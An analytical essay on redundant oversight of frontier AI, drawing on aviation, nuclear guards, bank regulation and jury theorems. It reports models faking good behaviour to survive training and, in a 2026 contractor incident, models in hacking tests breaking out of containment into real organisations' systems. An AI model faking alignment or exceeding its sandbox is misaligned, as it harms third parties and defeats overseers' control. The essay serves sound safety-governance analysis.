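Even if the overseers never all missed the same dangerous model, it would take a long time to show that they fail independently. Suppose each misses one dangerous model in ten, and they always miss the same ones. They would still have about a 4% chance of getting through 30 dangerous models without a shared miss. To rule out a β of 0.1 (one in ten misses shared) with similar confidence, they would need a clean record on about 300 dangerous models. By then the models, the tests and probably the overseers would have changed.

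Aviation regulators face the same difficulty, since nobody can test an airliner long enough to show that a critical system fails only once in a billion hours. Downer argues that regulators are confident mostly because they require new aircraft to resemble older ones with long safety records. Frontier AI has no comparable record, and developers want each new model to do things that earlier ones couldn't.

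### Weaknesses that alignment techniques share

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) presents a similar analysis of alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make AI systems behave as intended. It compares seven techniques against seven conditions under which they might fail.

Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current practice. In the first, people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. The second replaces the human raters with another AI system. The third uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model. According to Dung and Mai's table, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

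- The model's abilities become extreme, or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in its development to fake good behaviour.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing one.
- The model behaves well in training but carries the wrong lesson into new situations.

Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the training process that all three depend on. The techniques that avoid most of these weaknesses tend to be expensive. One is "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Its main weakness is that developers may not want to pay for a less capable system. Two other techniques have moderate costs, and each mostly works where the other fails. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which could expose a model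 that fakes good behaviour. Representation engineering alters the internal patterns that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and it avoids most of debate's weaknesses. Like every technique except Scientist AI, both remain vulnerable to the last condition on the list.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails differently from the others over a more reliable one that fails in the same way. This follows from the same arithmetic as for overseers, provided the techniques can work together, but nobody has shown that debate and representation engineering can. Dung and Mai's table records whether a weakness applies but not how likely it is, so it can't be used to estimate a beta factor. They call the analysis exploratory. It leaves out safety evaluations and most governance questions, so the results apply to overseers only by analogy. Still, a model that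 fakes good behaviour well enough to defeat its training is likely to cause problems for the people who test it too.

### One contractor, four developers

In 2026 a single set-up error affected four frontier developers at once. Irregular was running exercises in which the developers' models had to hack a simulated network to find hidden information. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but the error left a connection open. Some models then gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, often treating those systems as part of the exercise.

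The developers disclosed the incidents one at a time. Anthropic went first, on 30 July, reporting three incidents that involved six of 141,006 test runs in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that an error in Irregular's test environment had let its models onto the internet too. On 5 August, a Meta spokesperson also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (quoted in Willison, 2026). Google came last, seven weeks after Anthropic, and confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

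In early August, an Irregular spokesperson described the first three companies' incidents as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to Martin (2026) in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular later traced every disclosure to one underlying issue in a single test scenario, in its statement *Addressing Recent Incidents*. That doesn't quite match Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular's statement concentrates on one scenario, in which a made-up company's name happened to match a real web domain, so the two accounts may be compatible if the shared fault was the open connection.

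Bloomberg reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. Irregular usually has two or three days to complete thousands of simulations, so a tight schedule may have been part of the common cause.

Several layers of checking failed as well. Both Irregular and its customers could have checked whether the connection was closed. Anthropic acknowledges that checks on both sides might have prevented the incidents, and that neither company knew about the open connection until late July. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either. This was partly because the problem was hard to spot. Irregular says it occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a long run, and the logs of a hacking exercise are full of legitimate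 activity that looks suspicious.

The separate announcements made the common cause harder to see. Constantin points out that four developers losing control of their models would be evidence about what the models can do, whereas one badly configured test environment is a problem with a supplier. Someone looking at only one developer could easily focus on that developer's own failings. In an August letter that also identified Irregular's error, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked whether Meta's safeguards, containment and monitoring were adequate. Those were fair questions, but better safeguards at Meta would not have closed the connection for the other three developers.

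The incidents also show that a check can itself do damage. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8%. With four, it is about 3.9%, because the extra engines increase the risk of an explosion more than they reduce the risk of losing all power. Nobody knows whether hacking tests are close to adding more risk than they remove, and they may prevent much worse attacks after release. But each test of a capable model carries some risk, which the product rule leaves out.

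The Irregular case is weaker evidence for the kind of failure in the hospital example, in which four overseers wrongly clear a model. The failure here was in containment, the barriers that keep a model inside its test. None of the published statements shows that Irregular or the developers misjudged how dangerous a model was. If anything, the break-ins confirmed that the models could attack real systems. The case does show that four competing developers can depend on one contractor's set-up, and that all of them can miss an error there for weeks or months. An error in how that contractor scores its tests could presumably spread the same way.

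Not every similar incident that summer had the same cause. Britain's AI Security Institute also found that models had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test, but it had deliberately switched on the internet connection. According to OpenAI, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment that was supposed to contain them. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns against conflating that breakout with Irregular's error. Grouping these incidents together would overstate the role of a common cause and hide that the institute's monitoring worked.

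The way Irregular's error came to light is a point in favour of having several developers and evaluators. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, which prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own test records two days later. Anthropic found signs of internet access on the first day, stopped all its hacking tests, and had identified its three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular on 27 July, and on 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that its models had been involved as well. OpenAI thus learned of a second failure eight days after disclosing the first. If it had not disclosed the first, Anthropic might not have looked, and the open connection might have lasted longer.

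## The case that more overseers can mean less care

People sometimes do a job less carefully when they know that someone else is doing it too, whereas an aircraft engine runs just as well when the plane has three others. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to post more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the facilities less secure.

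Sagan saw three ways that adding guards could make security worse. One is a hidden common error. Any new guard might be working for the attackers, and a single insider may be able to defeat the whole force. Boeing weighed a similar risk, that an extra engine might explode, before giving its 777 two engines rather than three or more, according to a passage from Sagan in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*.

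Guards may also shirk, doing less because they expect others to do the work. Psychologists have found that bystanders, similarly, are less likely to report a crime when more people have witnessed it. The design researcher Don Norman suspected shirking when NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because of switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, argued that fewer reviewers would have had a better chance of finding the fault. That is a guess, and even diligent reviewers could have missed the fault if they all relied on the same incorrect drawing.

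The remaining danger is overcompensation, where people take more risk because they feel protected. Sagan cites research showing that laws requiring childproof caps on aspirin bottles led to more child poisonings, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

His main example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop a rubber ring from sealing a joint. Four senior Thiokol managers at first supported a delay. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second ring behind the first, but the cold disabled both rings.

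Others explain the decision differently. The official inquiry stressed the pressure to launch on schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to treat abnormal risks as normal. One manager recalled relying on the second ring, which supports Sagan's account but doesn't show that the managers would have delayed the launch if there had been only one ring.

### Backups that make a system harder to understand

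Backups can cause trouble even if everyone stays careful. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that extra warnings and safeguards make a system more complex, which may create new kinds of accident. According to Downer, Perrow thought the Space Shuttle had so many backups that even its designers could not predict its behavior.

During the Cold War, the US Air Force worried that a Soviet attack might begin by destroying its warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. It kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead so that, if contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether the base was still there. One of these bombers crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost the radar and its backup at once, and might have concluded that an attack had begun. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) takes the case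 from an earlier book by Sagan.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find Perrow's argument about backups compelling. They cite Michigan's Fermi reactor, where a piece of metal added for extra safety broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core. But they object that Perrow treats redundancy as the only way to make a system safer, and so concludes too quickly that accidents are inevitable. Engineers can also simplify a design or remove the hazard. Similarly, if a developer knew how to leave a dangerous ability out of an AI model, nobody would have to detect it.

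AI oversight already has some of this complexity. Every additional tester needs access to the model, a place to run it and an understanding of who is responsible for what. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular over internet access shows what can go wrong.

### How much care would overseers have to lose?

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) restates a simple model that Sagan used to illustrate shirking. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With two guards, each is 60% effective. An attack succeeds only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so the pair is 84% effective. With four guards, each is only 30% effective, and together they are 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, effective. With six guards, both individual and combined effectiveness fall to zero.

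Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist, replied that the result depends heavily on how the loss of care is modelled. If each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting 15 points, the loss from each added guard shrinks as the force grows. The table gives the effectiveness of the whole force under Sagan's assumption and two of Bunn's.

| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard multiplies by 0.85 | Each extra guard multiplies by 0.95 |
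|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 15 | 0% | 70% | Over 99% |

With a multiplier of 0.85, the force peaks near 92% and then keeps declining. It never collapses to zero, but 14 guards do slightly worse than one. With 0.95, there is almost no penalty for having too many. Bunn found the multiplying version more plausible because many facilities employ large numbers of guards, and their managers evidently don't believe that six are useless. That is a good argument against Sagan's particular numbers, but it doesn't help choose between 0.85 and 0.95. Bunn said that no public data showed the true shape of the curve, which might also differ between facilities and countries.

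He also gave other reasons why adding guards could make security worse or better. A facility that expands in a hurry may overwork its existing guards or hire people without proper background checks, and interviews at American nuclear plants suggested that both were happening after 2001. But some guards said they would run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and they might stand and fight if they had enough colleagues. Similarly, a small evaluator may be more willing to publish an awkward finding about a powerful developer if two other organisations are likely to confirm it.

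By the same rough arithmetic, shirking among AI overseers would have to be severe before adding overseers did harm. In the hospital example, a single overseer misses one dangerous model in ten. If failures are independent, adding a second overseer does harm only if each one's miss rate more than triples, to about 32%. With four overseers, each would have to miss more than 56% of dangerous models.

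A much smaller loss of care is enough to cancel the benefit of a second overseer if some models are hard for every overseer to catch. In the earlier example with easy and hard cases, a second overseer reduces the chance of a miss only from 10% to 8.3%, because each overseer catches just 9% of the hard models. If both relax a little and stop catching any hard models, that gain disappears, even though each one's overall miss rate rises only from 10% to 10.9%. Overseers are presumably also most tempted to leave the most demanding tests to somebody else.

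### Reasons to leave the work to others

Sagan and Bunn assume that people take less care when others share the job, while Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derives this from incentives. Each team member alone bears the effort of being careful, but all of them suffer if the whole team misses an error. With more colleagues, each member's own miss is less likely to matter, so each takes less care.

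For example, suppose that halving the miss rate takes roughly twice the effort, and that an overseer working alone would choose to miss one dangerous model in ten. In Cheng's model, two overseers would each miss about 21.5% of dangerous models, and 4.6% would get past both. Four overseers would each miss about 40%, and 2.5% would get past all of them. That is still better than one overseer, but it is 250 times the 0.01% given by the product rule. However many overseers were added, the chance that all of them miss a dangerous model would never fall below 1%.

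Whether extra members help depends on how quickly the effort needed to catch more mistakes grows. If each halving of the miss rate takes more effort than the last, a larger team misses less. If every halving takes the same effort, adding members makes no difference, and if each takes less than the last, a larger team misses more. The first case seems the most realistic for AI, since evaluators can run the obvious tests in days but may need months to build a difficult one. If so, shirking would waste much of the value of extra overseers but wouldn't make them harmful.

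Cheng assumes that team members all want the same thing. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, drops that assumption and uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. In Ting's model, a principal, such as a legislature, decides how many agents should handle a task. The agents choose their own policies or levels of effort, and their aims may differ from the principal's. Redundancy can help the principal when the agents disagree with her. It helps less when even one agent has aims close to hers, and several agents may then achieve less than one, because each has a reason to leave the work to the others. The principal may not need redundancy if she can take the task away from an agent.

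Suppose a government and its own institute both want a thorough search for hacking ability. Left alone, the institute would do the search. If the government also commissions two outside evaluators, the institute may wait for their results. But if every available overseer has some reason to please the developers, the government has no like-minded overseer to discourage, so a second overseer is worth more. In practice, a government may not know which situation it is in.

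Ting models one principal watching several agents. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* models several principals watching one agency, which is closer to a frontier developer's situation. An audit is costly, but all the principals learn its findings, so each would prefer that another pay for it. For some audit costs, they audit less than would serve their joint interests. AI overseers often publish their findings, which has obvious advantages, but by this reasoning it also gives other overseers a reason not to do their own audits.

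### A simulation of Sagan's argument

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, used a computer simulation in which managers hire guards whenever security seems inadequate. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, common-mode error and shirking, though shirking had a weaker effect than Sagan had suggested. Common-mode error reduced security. Shirking wasted guards and worsened the damage from common-mode error, but did not reduce security by itself. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire either, though it left the system more vulnerable to a common-mode error.

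The conference version of *How a System Backfires* simulates a guard force in which the common-mode error is infiltration. Managers hire more guards than they can supervise, and some of the new guards work for the attackers. Security falls, so the managers hire even more. The force does much better when managers expand supervision along with the number of guards.

The finding on shirking depends partly on the assumption that guards become less effective as the force grows beyond the number needed, but never fall below 55% of their original effectiveness. If a site needs ten guards, twelve do less than ten would, but twenty do slightly more. Under this assumption, hiring enough guards always makes up for shirking. Sagan's example had no such minimum, and the force collapsed. The simulation shows what follows from each assumption, and real guards might not fit either one.

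The paper's account of overcompensation may matter more for AI. Whenever security looks adequate, the managers open additional risky facilities. The numbers of guards and facilities grow together, and the system ends up close to its limit even if the attackers were weak at the start. A developer that released a riskier model each time its checks looked sufficient would behave in much the same way.

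Other specialists thought Sagan had gone too far. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that an earlier article, which Ghaffarzadegan identifies as Sagan's, had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, considered redundancy of little relevance to guarding nuclear sites. According to Ghaffarzadegan, he reasoned that one guard can't necessarily do the whole job alone, so a second isn't really a backup. The same is true of some AI overseers, since a team that tests a model's hacking ability can hardly back up a team that tests its knowledge of chemistry.

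### Shirking among AI overseers

Overseers can divide up the work without shirking. If a regulator accepts an evaluator's hacking tests and spends the time it saves on chemistry tests, oversight may improve. The regulator is shirking if it cites the evaluator's review in place of its own and does nothing else with the time, and so is a developer that drops an internal test because a government institute will probably run a similar one. An overseer that works hard may still defer to an earlier verdict, which is a separate problem called an information cascade.

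Shirking is a particular risk when reviewers work in sequence. In Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?*, a former head of a university department recalls that documents occasionally came out of a whole series of reviews with glaring errors. Everyone seemed to assume that someone else would read them carefully. The essay also suggests that American courts defer to legislatures on ordinary economic laws partly to avoid becoming a kind of insurance against careless legislation.

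Proving that an AI overseer has shirked would require knowing what it would have done alone. Releases without an outside check allow a rough comparison. For example, the British institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. If Anthropic tested that model more thoroughly than earlier ones the institute examined, that would suggest that outside tests make internal ones laxer, but only weakly, because a developer might test a more capable model more thoroughly anyway.

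The outside review of gpt-oss looks more like a division of labour, because the assessors scrutinised OpenAI's tests rather than trusting them. The open internet connection in Irregular's tests is a better candidate for shared oversight reducing care, because the contractor and its customers may each have assumed that the other had checked it. But a misunderstanding about the set-up would explain the lapse equally well, without anyone having decided to take less care. To tell which explanation is right, an investigator would need to know what staff at each company believed the other was checking, and whether they would have checked the connection themselves if working alone.

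## One regulator or several: the evidence from finance and security

If a single regulator is responsible for a company, the regulator's staff can't assume that another agency has checked the safeguards, and they can't blame another agency afterwards. Governments have tried both single and separate regulators in finance, where companies began to combine banking, insurance and securities trading while each business still had its own supervisor. Singapore and Norway merged their supervisors in the 1980s. By the end of 2004, 29 agencies worldwide supervised all three businesses, according to *Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?*, a 2006 comparison by Čihák and Podpiera.

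An integrated supervisor of this kind can also look at a company as a whole. With separate supervisors, one may find a group's bank sound and another may find its insurer sound, while neither adds up the risks across the group. Separate mandates can leave gaps, and companies can move towards the most lenient supervisor. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) describes how the mortgage lender Countrywide did so in 2007. After one federal agency had increased its scrutiny of the company's property appraisals and another had criticised a risky type of mortgage, Countrywide moved under a third agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision.

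The main objection to a single regulator is that nobody else checks its work. If two agencies failed independently, a merged agency would have to miss far fewer dangers than either of them to do as well as the pair. But if both find the same cases hard, the second agency adds little, and a merged one with more staff and a view of the whole company might well do better. The choice depends partly on how often the two agencies miss the same dangers, which is rarely known.

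### Comparisons between countries

Čihák and Podpiera measured the quality of bank supervision by how fully each country complied with international standards. They scored 65 countries on an index from 30 to 120, using assessments that mostly dated from 2000 to 2002. The 12 countries with integrated supervisors scored about 14 points higher on average, but they also tended to be richer and better governed. Allowing for the general quality of regulation reduced the gap to 8 points. Allowing for income instead reduced it to about 5, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

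A second comparison covered banking, insurance and securities supervision in 36 countries. Integrated supervisors still scored higher on some parts of the insurance and securities standards after adjusting for income, though only one of these differences was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The quality of integrated supervision was also more even across the three businesses. This gives some support to the argument about gaps, since an integrated supervisor seems less likely to neglect one part of a financial group. The mergers did not noticeably reduce supervisory staff.

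Čihák and Podpiera warn against inferring causation, because good supervisors may be more likely to merge. A supervisor can also comply with standards and still fail to notice that a bank is about to fail. Iceland, Ireland and the United Kingdom all had integrated supervisors by 2004, and all three had severe banking crises within a few years.

Masciandaro, Vega Pansini and Quintyn (2013), in *The economic crisis*, examined how economies fared in 2008 and 2009, using data they assembled on supervision in 102 countries. They measured how concentrated supervision was with an index that economists normally use for markets, which squares each body's share of the work and adds up the squares. A lone supervisor scores 1, while three with equal shares score one third. Countries with more concentrated supervision were less resilient. Central bank involvement made no significant difference.

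That result is weak evidence for having several supervisors, because the same study also associated greater supervisory independence and accountability with lower resilience. If these associations were causal, making supervisors less independent and accountable would improve resilience, which hardly anyone believes. Todesco, in *Financial Supervision and Central Banking*, a university summary of the research, adds that financial deregulation and better public-sector regulation also had negative associations. A likely explanation is that countries with large, open financial systems had both modern supervisors and more exposure to the crisis. The statistical model controlled for some such differences, but it could hardly have controlled for all of them.

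Neither study, then, can show what would happen if a particular government merged or split its supervisors. They also measure different things. An integrated supervisor could have better procedures on paper and still make a large mistake that no other body could correct.

### Two examiners for the same bank

Comparisons within one country have a different problem, because banks can choose their regulator. If banks with a strict regulator fail less often, that may be because cautious banks chose it. A fair test would send two regulators to the same bank regardless of its condition. American law came close to this after 1994, when federal and state examiners began taking turns at many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 under the same rules.

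Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare the examiners. The 2013 draft describes examinations from 1996 to 2010. It reports which side was responsible when a bank's rating changed:

| Change in rating | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

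Federal examiners made about 1.6 times as many downgrades as state examiners. Where the federal regulator was the Federal Reserve, its examiners made 2.7 times as many as state examiners. The gap was widest in the management rating, where examiners have the most discretion.

State examiners also tended to undo what federal examiners had done. The average rating worsened by 0.07 points at a federal examination, then improved by 0.05 at the state examination that followed. Some of those upgrades may have been deserved, because banks changed their behaviour under federal supervision. They held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits, while their lending grew no more slowly.

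But the leniency seems to have done harm. States whose examiners were softer than the federal ones had more bank failures, and more of their banks were unable to repay government rescue money. Banks where state and federal examiners differed more were also more likely to fail later. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the softness mainly to concern for the local economy and to a shortage of money and skilled staff. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that examiners went easy on banks that might later hire them.

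The rotation makes a causal reading of the difference in ratings fairly convincing. The evidence that leniency caused failures is weaker, because states with lenient examiners may have differed in other ways. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in the draft that inconsistent supervision makes regulation less effective, but in the abstract of the published article they wrote only that it may do so.

In a letter about an earlier version of the study, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS 2012) argued that federal and state examinations can't be treated as separate, because the examiners share findings and often attend the same meetings. It also rejected the assumption that the harsher rating must be the right one. The first objection weakens the study only somewhat. Coordination would normally bring the two sides' ratings closer together, yet a large gap remained, even when the researchers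 left out the larger banks where both sides commonly worked jointly. The second objection is fair, although the later failures suggest that the harsher examiners were often right.

The rotation provides only limited evidence about catastrophic misses. It covered only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination, and most were small. CSBS pointed out that community bank failures did not destabilise the whole financial system. The ratings also don't show how often both examiners missed the same fatal problem, so they can't provide a beta factor.

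Alternating bank examinations between federal and state regulators shows that a second overseer can weaken the first. When examiners take turns, the lenient one can relax the strict one's verdict a year later. If either could keep a bank under closer supervision, the lenient one would do no harm, because the strict one's verdict would stand. The draft also compares the rotation with the previous system, in which both regulators supervised a bank in every period. Supervision became significantly more lenient when they began taking turns. This favours simultaneous over alternating examinations, but it doesn't prove that two examiners are better than one, since the strict federal examiner alone might have done just as well.

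If the American and British AI institutes took turns testing new models, a developer could prepare more carefully for the stricter one. Some banks appear to have prepared this way for federal examiners, since the banks' reported profits and bad loans began to shift before the examiners arrived.

### Northern Rock and Washington Mutual

Britain had merged ten financial supervisors into one, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). In September 2007 the mortgage bank Northern Rock needed emergency support from the Bank of England, and its customers rushed to withdraw their savings. Eighteen months earlier, an FSA panel had decided the bank merited the lightest supervision and extended the gap between its major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008).

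The FSA's own auditors later found that the supervisory team had paid too little attention to the bank's business model as markets worsened. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* reports that managers had not properly reviewed the team's work and that nobody had kept records of key meetings. The agency's several layers of internal checking therefore failed together. An outside supervisor with its own view of Northern Rock might have questioned the three-year interval, but it might equally have accepted the FSA's judgement.

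The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, admitted that its supervision of Northern Rock had fallen below an acceptable standard, but said it was "impossible to judge" whether better work would have changed the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). Responsibility was at least clear enough for the agency to publish its failings within about six months and begin reforms.

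It was less clear who should deal with a bank that was already failing. Merging supervisors had removed some boundaries, but this job still involved the Treasury and the Bank of England as well as the FSA. The three had identified gaps in their arrangements in 2004 but did not make closing them a priority, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock*.

The United States kept its divided system and did no better. Washington Mutual, which failed in September 2008, was the largest bank failure in the country's history. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a congressional investigation largely blamed delayed action caused by inconsistent oversight from the bank's two regulators, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). CSBS considers the case a poor example of dual regulation because the FDIC had only backup authority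 over the bank, and the FDIC's own board, influenced by other regulators, had severely restricted its use. On this account, Washington Mutual had only one full regulator, and the FDIC could do little on its own. Many AI overseers are in a similar position to the FDIC's, with little independent power over a developer's management.

A second regulator noticed something odd about Citigroup's rating, but only when the government was already arranging a rescue. In November 2008 the FDIC's board met to consider emergency help for the company. Citigroup's main banking regulator still rated its access to cash at 3, the middle of the scale, while preparing for the possibility that its banks would have to close. The FDIC's chair, Sheila Bair, asked how both could be true. The main regulator replied that the rating anticipated the effect of the rescue. Bair answered that the FDIC did not rate banks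 that way.

Reformers drew opposite lessons from the 2008 financial crisis. In *Towards a new Architecture for Financial Stability*, Garicano and Lastra (2009) argued that each country should consolidate supervision further. Doran notes that Congress instead added new agencies in 2010, despite complaints that fragmentation had contributed to the crisis. Before the crisis, supervisors in both countries relied on the same credit ratings and risk models, and neither remedy alone would have removed that shared weakness.

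### Homeland security and the weapons laboratories

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States consolidated much of its domestic security in the Department of Homeland Security, which opened in 2003 and took in all or part of 22 agencies. Customs, immigration and agricultural inspectors at the border had answered to three departments and now worked for one. The merger was mainly meant to close gaps between agencies that did different jobs, so it removed less duplication than its size suggests.

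The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the merger on its list of high-risk undertakings from the start. In 2005 the new department struggled to respond to Hurricane Katrina, and some critics blamed the merger for weakening FEMA, the emergency agency the department had absorbed. A Senate committee's 2006 review, *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared*, found failures at every level of government. It recommended replacing FEMA with a stronger body but keeping that body inside the department. The merger did not end overlap either. A decade after the attacks, Doran still described a bewildering amount of fragmentation and duplication in counter-terrorism.

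In nuclear weapons design, by contrast, the US government went from one laboratory to two. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, built the first atomic bombs. In 1952 the government opened a second laboratory at Livermore, California, partly because some scientists and officials thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. Livermore's first test devices failed, but it later designed the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. Each laboratory can do much of the other's work, so it can criticise that work with some authority.

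The second laboratory became more important as a check after 1992, when the United States stopped test explosions. A flaw in a warhead might no longer show up in a test, so the government depends more on experts from one laboratory reviewing the other's conclusions. In 1995 an official task force led by the businessman Robert Galvin wanted to save money on duplication. It proposed that Livermore gradually give up its direct support of the weapons stockpile but continue to provide independent review for several years. President Clinton kept both laboratories in the weapons programme.

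A National Research Council committee returned to the subject in 2015, in *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories*. It valued the laboratories' reviews of each other's work and recommended new competitions in which teams would build prototypes and test them without a nuclear explosion. People who only review designs may eventually lose the skill to make them. Similarly, an AI institute that only read developers' test reports might lose the ability to build tests.

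The laboratories are less independent than their rivalry suggests. The University of California managed both for decades, and a third laboratory, Sandia, engineers the non-nuclear parts of both laboratories' weapons. No public record shows how many flaws each has caught that the other would have missed. Still, the two laboratories are a better model for redundant oversight than homeland security, because both can examine the same weapon in depth.

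### A single regulator for AI

Britain has no general AI regulator. Existing bodies deal with AI in their own fields, such as finance, medicines and data protection. On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

The argument for a single regulator of financial groups applies quite well to AI. A general-purpose model can give medical advice, approve loans and write software for hacking a hospital. A medicines regulator and a financial regulator might each be satisfied with the part it sees, and neither would be responsible for the hacking. People harmed by the model might also have to work out which regulator to complain to. A single regulator could gather scarce technical staff in one place, and ministers would know whom to question after a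 failure.

The best counterargument is that a single regulator is easier for industry to capture. A regulator of frontier AI would deal with a handful of wealthy companies that know far more about their models than it does. If it were the only official body with access to those models, a company would need to win over only that one. VoxEU's *Should Europe reconsider its supervisory governance?* describes an economic model, by Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, in which splitting the work between two supervisors makes capture harder. Each supervisor holds only part of the information and doesn't know what the other has found, so collusion with either is less valuable and costs more to arrange.

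The VoxEU proposal gives the two supervisors different mandates, one for individual banks and one for the stability of the whole system, so that banks can't play them off against each other as Countrywide did. The drawbacks are that companies have to report twice and the supervisors have to coordinate. For AI, one body might license models while another investigated incidents across all developers. This case is theoretical, and the two bodies could still fail together if both relied on the same company's test results.

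Mergers can also disrupt supervision. When Australia combined its financial supervisors, experienced people left and new recruits had to learn several industries at once. This lowered the quality of supervision for a while, according to an official review that Čihák and Podpiera summarise. Frontier AI developers now release models every few months, so even a temporary loss of experienced testers could leave several releases poorly checked.

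The effect of a new British regulator would depend largely on what it replaced. Nobody in Britain can now keep a frontier model off the market on safety grounds alone, so a regulator with that power would add an overseer. If it also absorbed the AI Security Institute, the same organisation would run the tests and defend the decisions based on them, and an error like the FSA's over Northern Rock could go unnoticed. If the institute kept its own staff, access to models and right to publish, it could contradict the regulator, and ministers would still know whom to hold responsible for the decision.

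## When several judgments are better than one

If the institute contradicted the regulator about a model, ministers would need to know how much the second verdict adds to the first. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied a version of this problem in 1785. In his jury theorem, a group votes between two answers, one of which is correct, and the majority decides. If each member is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a larger group is more likely to be right, and a very large one is almost certain to be.

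Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time. By the same calculation as for von Neumann's three voting machines, the majority of a three-judge panel is right 89.6% of the time, and the majority of a five-judge panel is right 94.2% of the time.

If each judge is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three judges and 31.7% with five. The judges also need to be about equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that a larger group can do worse if the new members are less competent. For example, if two judges who are right 60% of the time join one who is right 90% of the time, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time. Under the product rule, even a weak overseer reduces misses, because it can raise the alarm but can't outvote anyone.

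### Judges who see the same evidence

Keeping judges apart does not make their errors independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, without letting them talk to one another. If the published figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will get the answer wrong. A theory they all learned, or weather that gives them all a headache, could have the same effect.

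The same problem arises in court, where every juror hears the same witnesses. Dietrich and List (2004) argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that the votes then depend on the evidence rather than directly on the truth. They prove that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence is misleading in one trial in ten, extra jurors can raise accuracy towards 90% but no further.

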